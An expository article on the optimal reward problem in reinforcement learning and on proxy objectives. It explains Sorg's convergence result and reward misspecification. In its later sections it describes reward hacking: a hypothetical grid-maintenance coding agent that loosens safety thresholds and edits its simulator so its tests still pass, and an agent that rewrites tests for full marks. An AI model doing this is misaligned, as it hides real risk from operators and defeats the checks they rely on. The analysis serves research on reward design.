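# Optimal agent rewards when the designer's own objective is only a proxy

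## Designer objectives, agent rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents (programs or robots) learn by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical signal, the reward. The optimal reward problem is to choose the reward that leads an agent to serve its designer best. This reward often differs from the designer's own objective, even though that objective is the natural choice. An agent with too little time, memory or foresight may serve its designer better when it is given a different reward, but an agent without such limits gets no advantage from the difference.

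Researchers who study this problem usually assume that the designer can write down the objective. In practice, designers mostly use a stand-in, such as a test score, a formula, or a network trained on people's opinions. A stand-in that differs from what the designer wants is a proxy.

### Agents, histories and returns

At each time step, an agent receives an observation from its environment and picks an action, and the environment then produces the next observation. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. Often the agent can choose well using only a short summary of the history, called the state. In a simple maze, for example, the agent needs to know which square it is on but not how it got there.

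A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. The environment and the policy may both be random, so one policy can produce many histories. The agent's task is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over those histories, weighted by their probabilities.

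*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example in which the return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. An agent that maximises expected return will therefore choose this policy over staying parked, although few passengers would.

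### One reward function with two jobs

The standard setting uses one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its behaviour. An agent is better if it collects more reward. The learning algorithm also receives these rewards step by step, so different rewards would lead to different behaviour.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates the designer's objective from the agent's reward, using evolution as its starting point. Natural selection favours reproductive success over a lifetime, yet animals also find food, play and exploration rewarding, and these have at best an indirect connection with the number of their descendants. In the paper, a fitness function scores the whole history of an agent's life, and a separate reward function inside the agent drives its learning. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest expected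 fitness, whatever form that function takes.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, put a human designer where evolution had been. Let M be the environment and G(R) the agent G with the reward function R built into it. Letting G(R) act in M produces a history h, which is partly random. The designer has an objective reward function R_O, and adding up its values over the history gives the designer's return, U_{R_O}(h). The optimal reward problem is to find

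$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{R_O}(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right].$$

The designer installs a candidate reward, runs the agent, scores its behaviour by the designer's own objective, averages the scores over many runs, and keeps the candidate with the highest average. The agent's search for behaviour that earns a high R therefore runs inside the designer's search for an R that leads to behaviour the designer likes. The set 𝓡 contains the candidates, and it has to be restricted because nobody could search through every possible function from histories to numbers.

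If 𝓡 includes R_O, the optimal reward does at least as well as R_O, because the designer could have picked R_O. Whether it does better depends on the agent.

### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a six-by-six grid divided into quarters by walls with gaps. One corner holds food and another holds water. Their locations change between lifetimes but stay fixed within each lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then has a 0.1 probability of returning at each later step.

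Fitness counts only the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not directly increase it. But the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and it needs to drink about every ten steps on average, so it cannot stay beside the food.

The agent learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state, corrects the estimates after each step and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The rewards could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination. The researchers searched 3,240 such functions and judged each at its best settings for learning speed and exploration, so that none could score higher merely because the learner had been tuned to suit it.

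A fitness-based reward has one value for being not hungry and another for everything else, so it ignores thirst. Many rewards beat the best of these, and every reward that did so also penalised thirst, in the sense that it gave a hungry agent less when it was thirsty than when it was not. The overall winner had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

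The bottom row looks odd because it gives a higher reward for being thirsty. Singh and colleagues excluded the not-hungry states when they measured the thirst penalty, because the agent is so rarely in them. In the top row, the penalty is 0.04.

Thirst is not part of the fitness function, but it belongs in the reward because eating fails when the agent is thirsty. With a fitness-based reward, the agent gets no sign that water is useful until it has drunk, crossed the grid and eaten. The learning algorithm then has to pass credit for the meal back to the drink, one step at a time. A penalty for thirst gives the agent that signal immediately. The penalty can be built into the reward because thirst prevents eating in every version of the grid, whereas the location of the water changes between lifetimes and the agent has to learn it each time.

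The penalty also has to be small. Fitness peaks at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value beat the best fitness-based reward. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best reward did, but as a result it ate too rarely. The simplest reward, positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. The researchers guess that it fails to encourage exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, so a slightly negative reward for ordinary hungry steps makes everything it has tried look worse than what it hasn't, while a reward of zero does not.

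Sorg found a starker case in a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a fish at 1.0 and a worm at 0.04. To get a fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between roughly 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function reversed the designer's ranking: it strongly rewarded eating worms and strongly penalized eating fish. This works because an agent with so short a life could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit from it.

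The best reward also depends on the learner. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for a modified Hungry-Thirsty task by how well a Q-learning agent did with each. When they changed the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough if the agent had unlimited learning time and was sure to reach the best policy.

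### Three quantities: V, P and R

The Hungry-Thirsty experiment needs only two functions because the fitness count is, by stipulation, all that anyone wants from the agent. Real designers are seldom in that position, and Sorg is open about it. His example is a self-driving car whose designer rewards it for arriving and punishes it for crashing, only to find it driving on the shoulder of the road because nobody told it not to. He sets the difficulty aside and assumes that designers understand their own preferences. Dropping the assumption calls for a third quantity:

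- V, the intended objective, is what the designer actually wants, whether or not anyone can write it down.
- P, the written objective, is what the designer can state or compute, and the score by which the designer compares agents.
- R, the agent reward, is the reward function built into the agent to guide its behaviour.

V and P both score whole histories, while R assigns rewards as a history unfolds. When P differs from V, P is a proxy, and the difference is the misspecification. The optimal reward problem is to choose the R whose agent has the highest expected P. It uses P rather than V because P is the one the designer can compute.

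In a robotics task from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), V is for a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The benchmark automatically checks whether the package has reached the target, and this check can serve as P. R is code that rewards the humanoid at each moment for things like being close to the package. Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes such code and revises it using statistics, produced a humanoid that threw the package. The throw passes the check but plainly violates the instruction to push the package gently.

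Papers distinguish these quantities in different ways, and several use one function for two of them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, the designer's preferences are r\* and the agent optimises an approximation r̂, which is both P and R.

| Work | V | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | same as P | fitness function | reward function |
| Sorg | same as P | objective return, from R_O | agent's reward function |
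| Booth and colleagues | same as P | true task performance metric | reward function an expert writes |
| Muslimani and colleagues | human stakeholder's preferences | practitioner's reward function | same as P |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* | r\* | r̂ | same as P |
| Lee and colleagues | behaviour the instruction describes | score function | reward code |

V need not have the form of a reward function. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from preferences over histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express those preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four come from standard utility theory: any two options can be compared; preferences are not circular; mixing both options with the same third one does not change their order; and any outcome ranked between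 two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The fifth governs how preferences change when the same step is added before two different histories. Even ordinary objectives, such as "make as many deliveries as possible, provided the expected number of accidents stays under a limit", can violate the third and fourth axioms.

### How designers make a written objective

The oldest method is hand-coding. The designer picks out measurable features of the situation and assigns numbers to them, and the same code often serves as both P and R. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning do this for the Hungry-Thirsty task. The participants knew that the score would be the number of steps without hunger. Even so, 53% submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, an agent that perfectly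 optimized the submitted reward would score worse than one that optimized the step count. One participant gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most of the participants had rated how good each state was and overlooked that rewards add up over time. The faulty rewards failed to match a P that can be stated in one line, and designers often have no such statement of V to check a reward against.

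Designers who cannot write a formula for good behaviour may still recognise it when they see it, and a second method makes use of that. People look at two pieces of behaviour, a and b, which may be two clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each piece of behaviour a score P(a) such that the scores predict the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons in statistics:

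$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{P(a)}}{e^{P(a)} + e^{P(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(P(a) - P(b))}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. With a lead of 1 point, people should pick the higher-scoring option about 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2 points, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log Pr(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Once trained, the network can score behaviour that no person has looked at, and engineers typically use it directly as the reward for training an agent, which makes it both P and R. The comparisons can also come from vision-language models, networks that handle images as well as text, and Lee and colleagues cite several systems that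 use them this way.

The remaining method is to score the behaviour directly, without a hand-written formula for good conduct or a network trained on comparisons. A person marks an essay out of ten, or a test suite counts how many tests the agent's program passes. The package check in the humanoid study is another example. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 watch five videos of each trained policy and rate each video four times, from 1 to 5, for how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. On the humanoid tasks, their system and Eureka had comparable success rates on the automatic checks, but their system had higher ratings. The ratings call for some caution, because the system had revised its reward code using similar judgments from GPT-5, a model by the same developer. The thrown packages are more convincing, since anyone can see them in the videos.

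## Why an unlimited agent can be given the designer's objective

A penalty for thirst helped the Hungry-Thirsty agent because the agent learned slowly. An agent that could work out the best way to live from the fitness count alone would not need the penalty. Sorg generalized this into the convergence result, the claim that a reward that differs from the designer's objective helps only by making up for some limit on the agent, so an agent without limits gains nothing from it. The argument treats P as exactly what the designer wants, so P and V are the same in this section.

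### Four agents

From the outside, an agent is just its policy, a mapping from histories to actions. On the inside it has a reward function R and a collection of other settings, written θ: its learning algorithm, how many steps ahead it plans, what it remembers. Together they make the agent G(R, θ), and the designer's expected score now depends on both:

$$J(R,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,P(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R,\theta)\rangle\,\right].$$

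Θ is the set of settings that the designer's computer can run, and Θ̄ is the larger set without that limit. For any reward and any mapping from histories to actions, Θ̄ contains a setting that makes an agent with that reward follow that mapping.

Sorg compares four agents. Each is the highest scorer on J among the agents that its row and column allow:

| | Affordable settings (Θ) | All settings (Θ̄) |
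|---|---|---|
| Objective reward R_O | A: limited, objective reward | B: unlimited, objective reward |
| Any reward in 𝓡 | C: limited, best reward | D: unlimited, best reward |

The candidate set 𝓡 includes R_O.

Most of the ranking follows from the sizes of the sets. The best member of a set scores at least as well as the best member of any part of it. Moving from A to B, the designer keeps the same reward and has more settings to choose from, so B scores at least as well as A. Moving from A to C adds rewards instead, with the same effect. D has both freedoms, so neither B nor C can beat it:

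$$J_A \le J_B \le J_D, \qquad J_A \le J_C \le J_D.$$

This leaves open how B compares with C, since one has better machinery and the other a better reward.

### Why the two unlimited agents tie

The score J depends on R and θ only through what the agent does. Two agents that act alike after every history produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so they get the same score even if their internal rewards differ. Let J\* be the highest score that any mapping from histories to actions can reach.

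D cannot score above J\*, because D is itself such a mapping. B reaches J\*, because Θ̄ contains a setting that makes an agent with the objective reward carry out the best mapping, and the designer picks settings by their score. Since B scores J\* and D can do no better, they tie. The full ranking is then

$$J_A \le J_C \le J_B = J_D.$$

An unlimited agent can still be uncertain about its environment, because it acts on a history that holds only what it has observed. If the designer is unsure which of several environments the agent will face, Sorg treats them as a single environment that begins with a hidden random draw. The best mapping from histories to actions for that environment explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. An extra reward for curiosity therefore also makes up for a limit in the agent. An agent that kept a probability for every possible environment and accounted for the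 value of new information when planning would explore properly without the extra reward, but this usually requires far too much computation.

Despite the tie, an unlimited agent can still do badly with some rewards. If its settings make it maximise whatever reward it has, a bad reward will make it behave badly, and very capably. Even the objective reward is enough for such an agent only if the agent adds up rewards the same way the designer does. Sorg notes that designers often break this condition by training Q-learning agents on discounted rewards and then judging them on undiscounted totals. His definition of B avoids the problem because it uses the designer's own score to select the settings.

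### From conjecture to result

The claim first appeared as a conjecture in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), where Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared six agents, labelled A to F. They conjectured that E, the limited agent with the best reward in their table, performs as well as F, the unlimited agent with the best reward. Read literally, this means that a good reward can always make a limited agent perform as well as the best possible one.

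They argued that unlimited agents can already maximise the designer's return, so they need no other reward. That explains a tie between F and C, the 2010 letter for the unlimited agent with the objective reward, rather than the pair they named. The letter E is probably a slip, since a label in the paper's results graph also uses it for the unlimited agent.

Sorg's thesis, a year later, drops the extra column, reletters the agents and states as fact that the two unlimited agents tie. Its one-sentence argument is that the unlimited agent with the objective reward is already optimal by the designer's measure. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists the claim among available results and credits it to the 2010 paper, which had called it a conjecture. Treating it as a result is fair, because the definition of Θ̄ leaves little to prove.

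Bratman and colleagues also make the condition easier to apply. They require the agent to be unlimited "with respect to" its environment, so a planner that looks eight steps ahead can count as unlimited in a small maze but very limited at chess. They summarise the result as showing that only limited agents benefit from a different reward, though not every limited agent does. Sorg claims a strict improvement for "many environments" and supports that claim with experiments.

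### What shrinks as the limits go

The gain from choosing a better reward is J_C − J_A. Since C can never beat B, the ranking puts a ceiling on this gain:

$$0 \le J_C - J_A \le J_B - J_A.$$

The right-hand side of the inequality is how far the limited agent with the objective reward falls short of the best possible agent. As better machinery reduces this shortfall to zero, the gain must also go to zero, though it may rise along the way. If the designer adds settings that leave the shortfall unchanged, the inequality doesn't guarantee that the gain will shrink.

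The gain converges, but the reward itself need not converge to the objective. Many rewards lead an unlimited agent to the same best behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999, gives a less obvious family. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole discounted lifetime the additions cancel in pairs:

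$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\right] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best one stays best. A limited agent may still behave differently, because a planner that looks only three steps ahead can use Φ as a hint about what comes after those steps.

Sorg describes an extreme reward that gives 0 for the action a chosen policy would take and −1 for every other action. If the chosen policy is the best one, an unlimited agent will follow it, and so will an agent that looks only one step ahead and understands nothing about its environment. Such a reward can look nothing like the designer's objective, but to write it the designer must already know the best action in every situation, which is what the agent was supposed to find out. A reward given only for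 reaching a goal leaves the agent to work out which actions lead there, and Sorg expects agents to do better with such rewards the less limited they are.

If 𝓡 includes step-by-step instructions of this sort, a limited agent can match an unlimited one, and the literal version of the 2010 conjecture is true. With a narrower set of rewards, the conjecture can fail, as an experiment in the same paper showed.

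### Worms in three corridors

Sorg and colleagues built a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors connected only at the left. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two, chosen at random. The objective is the average number of worms eaten per step over an infinite lifetime, so the speed of learning does not affect it.

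The agent sees everything and learns how the grid works by counting what follows each action. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the action with the highest predicted reward, choosing at random between ties. The agent is limited by how far ahead it plans. If the worm is too far away to reach within that many steps, every action has the same predicted objective reward, so the agent moves at random.

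To get the agent moving, the researchers added a novelty bonus to its reward for eating. Each action earned 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that situation. The bonus is zero for an action it took one step ago and close to 1 for one it has not taken for a long time. Two weights set the balance between food and novelty, and only their ratio matters, because doubling both changes none of the agent's choices. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the weights that earned the most worms over 10,000 steps. They then compared the best weights with the objective reward alone over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials.

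The designed reward brought no gain at depth 0, where the agent does no planning and acts at random with any reward, or at depth 8 and above. It helped considerably between those depths, most of all toward the middle of the range. At some depths it improved performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning with the objective reward.

The gain at depth 8 had to be zero. The ends of the top and bottom corridors are six moves apart, eating takes a seventh action, and this planner credits the reward one step after the meal, so an agent that looks eight steps ahead can plan a path to any worm. The experiment adds to the proof by showing that the gain rises from zero and then falls back to zero as planning depth increases. The researchers expect the same pattern for other kinds of limits, but an experiment on a nine-square grid is weak evidence for that.

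A second study, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, reached the same result with a different method. An algorithm adjusted the reward while the agent acted in a version of the grid where one move in ten went astray. Planners of depth 6 gained nothing from the adjustment, but shallower planners benefited. Depth 6 in this study reaches as far as the most distant worm, because the planner also counts the reward for its final action. When the algorithm could set a separate reward for every action in every situation, even the shallowest planners approached the best possible score. With rewards built from a few measures of novelty, planners of depth 0 to 2 settled below that score.

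### Unlimited foresight with poor sight

An agent that can plan to unlimited depth may still be limited in other ways. In their next experiment, Sorg and colleagues gave the agent unlimited planning depth but hid the worm until the agent was standing on it. The agent learned and planned as though its current view showed everything about its environment, so it could not remember which corridors it had already checked.

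| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Objective reward | about 0.00001 |
| Best designed reward | 0.0745 |
| Unlimited agent | 0.1153 |

With the objective reward, the agent ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while random wandering would have found about 1,200. After finding food at the end of a corridor, the agent expected that more might appear there at any moment, so it kept returning to the same empty spot. The best of the designed rewards gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of food, which was enough to overcome this false expectation and send the agent around the corridors.

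The unlimited agent in the table kept track of where the worm could still be and used this in planning. It could not see the worm either, so it sometimes tried the wrong corridor first. Calculated from the distances, the best search takes an average of 8⅔ steps per worm, or 0.1154 worms per step, which almost exactly matches the measured figure. An agent that could see the worm would need only 6⅓ steps. No choice of reward can remove the extra 2⅓ steps, because they result from the agent's limited sight.

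The gap between 0.0745 and 0.1153 is the evidence against the literal conjecture. This gap depends on the experiment's narrow set of rewards, in which only the two weights could vary.

In a third experiment, the best reward led the agent to avoid a dark room that Sorg thinks an unlimited agent would probably walk through. The room covered two squares in the middle of the grid, and the agent could not tell them apart. With the objective reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. When the researchers added a penalty for places where the agent's predictions kept failing and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried, it learned to take the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The best possible agent that avoids the room eats 0.0903.

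The same weights also raised the score from 0.0335 to 0.0782 in a grid with no dark room, where a strong fan blew the agent off course in a way its model could not represent. This suggests that the reward suited the agent's weakness more than it suited the layout of either grid, although the researchers designed both grids to expose such weaknesses.

### The cost of finding a better reward

These comparisons leave out the computing time needed to find a good reward. Bratman and colleagues included it by comparing agents with the same computing time per decision. One group used all of its time to plan with the objective reward. The other planned less deeply and used the time saved to learn a better reward. In a larger version of the corridors, learning the reward worked better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, deeper planning with the objective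 reward worked better, and at depth 11 it was optimal.

The gain from using a different reward shrinks towards zero as the agent improves, but searching for one still takes effort. The search therefore stops being worthwhile before the agent is free of all limits, which strengthens the practical case for using the designer's objective as the reward.

### What Sorg assumes about the designer

All of this depends on P being the right score. The proof never uses that premise, and the designer has to supply it. Bratman and colleagues take the human's objective as known from the start, and so does Sorg, who assumes that the designer "understands his or her own preferences". Sorg acknowledges that this is often untrue. Designers build an agent that achieves its goals, he writes, and then find that those goals "were defined poorly", as in his example of the self-driving car on the shoulder of the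 road. He leaves that problem to research on preference elicitation, which studies how to find out what people want.

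## What the result says when the written objective is a proxy

The convergence result applies even to the designer of Sorg's self-driving car, which drives on the shoulder. If the car's planner had no limits, no other reward would score better on the written objective, so the score would give the designer no reason to change anything. The designer still has a reason to make changes because P differs from V.

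### The proof works for any score

Sorg's proof requires the score to depend only on what the agent does, but the score can measure anything. P can therefore replace the designer's objective throughout the proof, whether or not it matches V. P could even be the number of left turns the car makes. An unlimited agent rewarded for left turns would make as many as any agent could, no other reward would make it turn left more, and the ranking J_A ≤ J_C ≤ J_B = J_D would still hold. Because the proof doesn't depend on what P measures, it cannot help a designer find out whether P is misspecified.

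### Two ways to score the same agent

Let P(π) be the expected score of a policy π under the written objective, and V(π) its expected score under the intended objective. Let π_P be the policy an agent follows when it maximises P, and π_V the available policy with the highest V.

If the designer scores agents by P, the convergence result applies as Sorg stated it. The designer should give an unlimited agent P as its reward, and the agent will follow π_P. The result implies nothing about V(π_P), which could be the best achievable value or worse than leaving the agent switched off.

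If the designer could score agents by V, P would be an optimal reward only when π_P also had the highest possible V. Several policies can tie for the highest P, and the agent picks only one, so P may not be optimal even if one of the tied policies has the highest V. For example, the humanoid that throws its package maximises P just as well as one that pushes it gently.

When π_P falls short of π_V, some other reward would serve the designer better, such as Sorg's step-by-step reward with π_V as the chosen policy. This reason to depart from P can remain however capable the agent is. An agent that can work out for itself why water matters no longer needs a penalty for thirst, but it still needs a penalty for driving on the shoulder, because better planning doesn't add what the designer left out of P.

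Scoring by V requires a narrower definition of an unlimited agent. Sorg's set Θ̄ pairs every reward with every behaviour, so a designer who picked settings by V could install P as the reward and then choose a setting that makes the agent ignore it. All rewards would tie, but only because none would affect the agent's behaviour. From here on, an unlimited agent is one that maximises its reward.

### Why the designer cannot simply score by V

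To find the reward that scores best by V, a designer would have to run a search like the one that found the thirst penalty and compute V for each candidate. But designers cannot compute V, which is why they use a proxy. If they could, they would use V as P.

Designers can still watch an agent and object to what it does, as Sorg's designer does on finding the car on the shoulder. This brings V into the process, but slowly, because someone has to watch every candidate. A search over thousands of rewards soon needs an automatic substitute for the watcher, which would be another proxy.

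Monitoring also fails when the damage is hard to see. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. P depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises, and an operator may notice nothing until the blackout happens.

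The paper acknowledges that a designer can usually change P to rule out any particular failure once someone has identified it, but objects that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

### How much a close proxy can cost

A designer who cannot compute V may still have grounds for thinking that P is close to it. Suppose that P and V differ by at most e on every policy available to the agent. Then

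$$V(\pi_P) \;\ge\; P(\pi_P) - e \;\ge\; P(\pi_V) - e \;\ge\; V(\pi_V) - 2e.$$

The first inequality holds because P and V are close on π_P, the policy the agent follows. The second holds because the agent chose π_P to maximize P. The third holds because P and V are also close on the policy the designer would have wanted. Regret is the intended value lost by following a policy instead of the best available one, so the regret of π_P is at most 2e.

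No bound smaller than 2e holds in general. If P is e too low for the best policy and e too high for another, the two can tie on P while their intended values differ by 2e, and the agent may pick the worse one.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent that writes software has three possible policies. The exploit gets full marks without doing the work, for example by rewriting the tests.

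| Policy | P | V | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Sloppy work | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A weak agent that cannot find the exploit has only the first two policies. For this agent e is 0.1, so maximising P can reduce intended value by at most 0.2. Sloppy work would reduce it by 0.6, so the guarantee alone rules it out. The agent does careful work and loses no intended value.

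A stronger agent can also reach the exploit. Now e is 1, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2. The largest possible loss in the table is 0.8, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The agent picks the exploit, and the loss is the full 0.8.

P is the same function in both cases. A designer who tested the weak agent thoroughly would have correctly measured e as 0.1, but e depends on which policies the agent can reach as well as on P and V.

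The designer could prevent the loss with a reward of 0.8 for careful work, 0.3 for sloppy work and nothing for the exploit. The stronger agent would then do careful work, and the intended value would rise from 0 to 0.8. But a designer who compares rewards by P would reject this one, because P would fall from 1.0 to 0.8.

If an agent comes within δ of the highest P, the same steps give a regret of at most 2e + δ. The convergence result concerns δ, which shrinks to zero as the agent's limits are removed, but e can grow because a more capable agent has more policies to choose from.

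### What a careful designer still gets wrong

Even a careful designer can forget a situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where possible. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she trains a system to recognise them and bases the reward on its output. The robot then comes across lava, which the system was not trained to recognise. The system's output is therefore meaningless, the reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

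More testing on grass and dirt would not have revealed the problem, because a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour wherever there is no lava. So e can be zero on Alice's test ground even though it is very large in the wider world.

The same problem can arise when two sensors start to give different readings. In another of the paper's examples, both sensors distinguish grass from targets in the training area, but the new area has some squares that one sensor reads as grass and the other reads as a target. The reward relies on one of the sensors, and a robot that takes the reward literally heads for those squares. Alice could not have learned from the training area that her choice of sensor mattered.

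Designers may also care about things the agent cannot observe. Sorg assumes they do not, since this makes the designer's objective easier to compare with the agent's reward, but he notes that the optimal reward problem does not need the assumption. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does. Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to be quiet, but the robot has no microphone. A noisy trip and a quiet one may look identical to the robot, and any reward based on its observations will then be the same for both. The designer could listen during training and lower the reward for noisy trips, but that correction would end when the designer stopped listening.

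Some preferences cannot be expressed with the usual kind of reward, a Markov reward, even if the designer knows exactly what those preferences are. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

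One example has two states and two actions. The designer wants the agent to use a different action in each state, and does not mind which action goes with which state. To make both of those policies optimal, a Markov reward has to make both actions optimal in both states. But then it is also optimal to use the same action in both states, which the designer wanted to exclude.

Another example is the instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, when the state is only the agent's position. If every direction is optimal on every square, then paths that change direction are optimal too.

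To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets at each setting, and nearly every setting included some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share that could be expressed fell as the policies within a set became less alike. People would rarely ask for a random set of policies, so these proportions may not carry over to real tasks, but the failures also occur outside specially built examples.

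A designer can often avoid the problem by adding some history to the state. If the state also records the agent's first move, a penalty for later moving in a different direction becomes a Markov reward. Sorg's definition permits rewards that depend on the whole history, but Abel and colleagues exclude them, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that agents may struggle to learn from such rewards.

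For a known, finite environment, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. The designer has to supply the task, such as a full set of acceptable policies, so the algorithm helps express V but not discover it. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer like Alice, who doesn't know where the robot will end up, may therefore have no correct Markov reward to write.

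Designers can also be wrong about the agent. According to *Expectation Alignment* (2024), people choose a reward partly by predicting how the agent will act on it, so the reward reflects their beliefs about the agent as well as their wishes. The paper defines a reward as misspecified when the agent's resulting policy does not meet the user's expectations. By that definition, a reward can be misspecified for one agent but not for another, even if the user wants the same thing from both.

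### Limited agents and limited designers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast *Inverse Reward Design* with the earlier research on optimal rewards by Singh, Sorg and their colleagues. In the earlier research, the agent is bounded, or limited, and the designer knows the right objective, whereas in *Inverse Reward Design* the designer is bounded, and the reward differs from the true objective because designers make mistakes.

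Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the agent's reward a proxy in both cases, which can hide how different the cases are. When the agent is bounded, R differs from P to compensate for the agent's limits, and a more capable agent would not need the difference. The difference between P and V that comes from a bounded designer is a defect. Making the agent more capable does not repair this defect and may expose it, as happens when the software agent becomes able to reach the exploit.

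Their formal version of reward design scores behaviour by the true reward, r\*. The designer has a model of the agent and of the world where she expects it to work, and she tries to choose the proxy whose agent will earn the most true reward there. They assume she does this approximately well in that world, but not necessarily in others. So in the expected world she can roughly solve the problem of scoring by V, perhaps by watching the agent and adjusting the reward until the agent behaves as she wants.

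Even this assumption may be optimistic, since many of Booth and colleagues' participants wrote faulty rewards for a task whose scoring they knew. If the assumption holds, the written reward is good evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that the agent infer the intended reward from the written one.

### Natural selection and training scores

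The optimal reward problem began as a model of evolution, and the comparison partly extends to AI laboratories, where the training score plays the role of fitness. Singh and colleagues argue that evolved rewards turn distant pressures on fitness into immediate pressures on behaviour, which is why an animal enjoys drinking without knowing how drinking helps it leave descendants. A laboratory may likewise get more from a limited system by rewarding useful intermediate steps.

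The comparison between natural selection and training fails here because a training score is only a proxy. Natural selection acts on actual reproductive success, so an animal cannot spread its traits by merely appearing to have offspring. A training score is a measure that somebody built, such as the number of tests passed or the output of a reward model. Training will reinforce a program that passes every test even if the program is wrong.

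Even the simulations of evolution use a proxy. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues add a point of fitness each time the agent eats, as a surrogate for reproductive success, and they remark that they could just as well have used a procreation event. The choice does no harm in the simulation, where only eating counts, but it would matter elsewhere. A farmer who bred animals only for how much they ate would get big eaters, whether or not they were healthy or fertile. Such breeding resembles the laboratory more closely than natural selection does, because the farmer wants something and selects by a measure of it.

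Evolution is good evidence that a limited agent can benefit when R differs from P. It gives no evidence about agents selected by a mistaken P, because natural selection has no written objective that could be mistaken.

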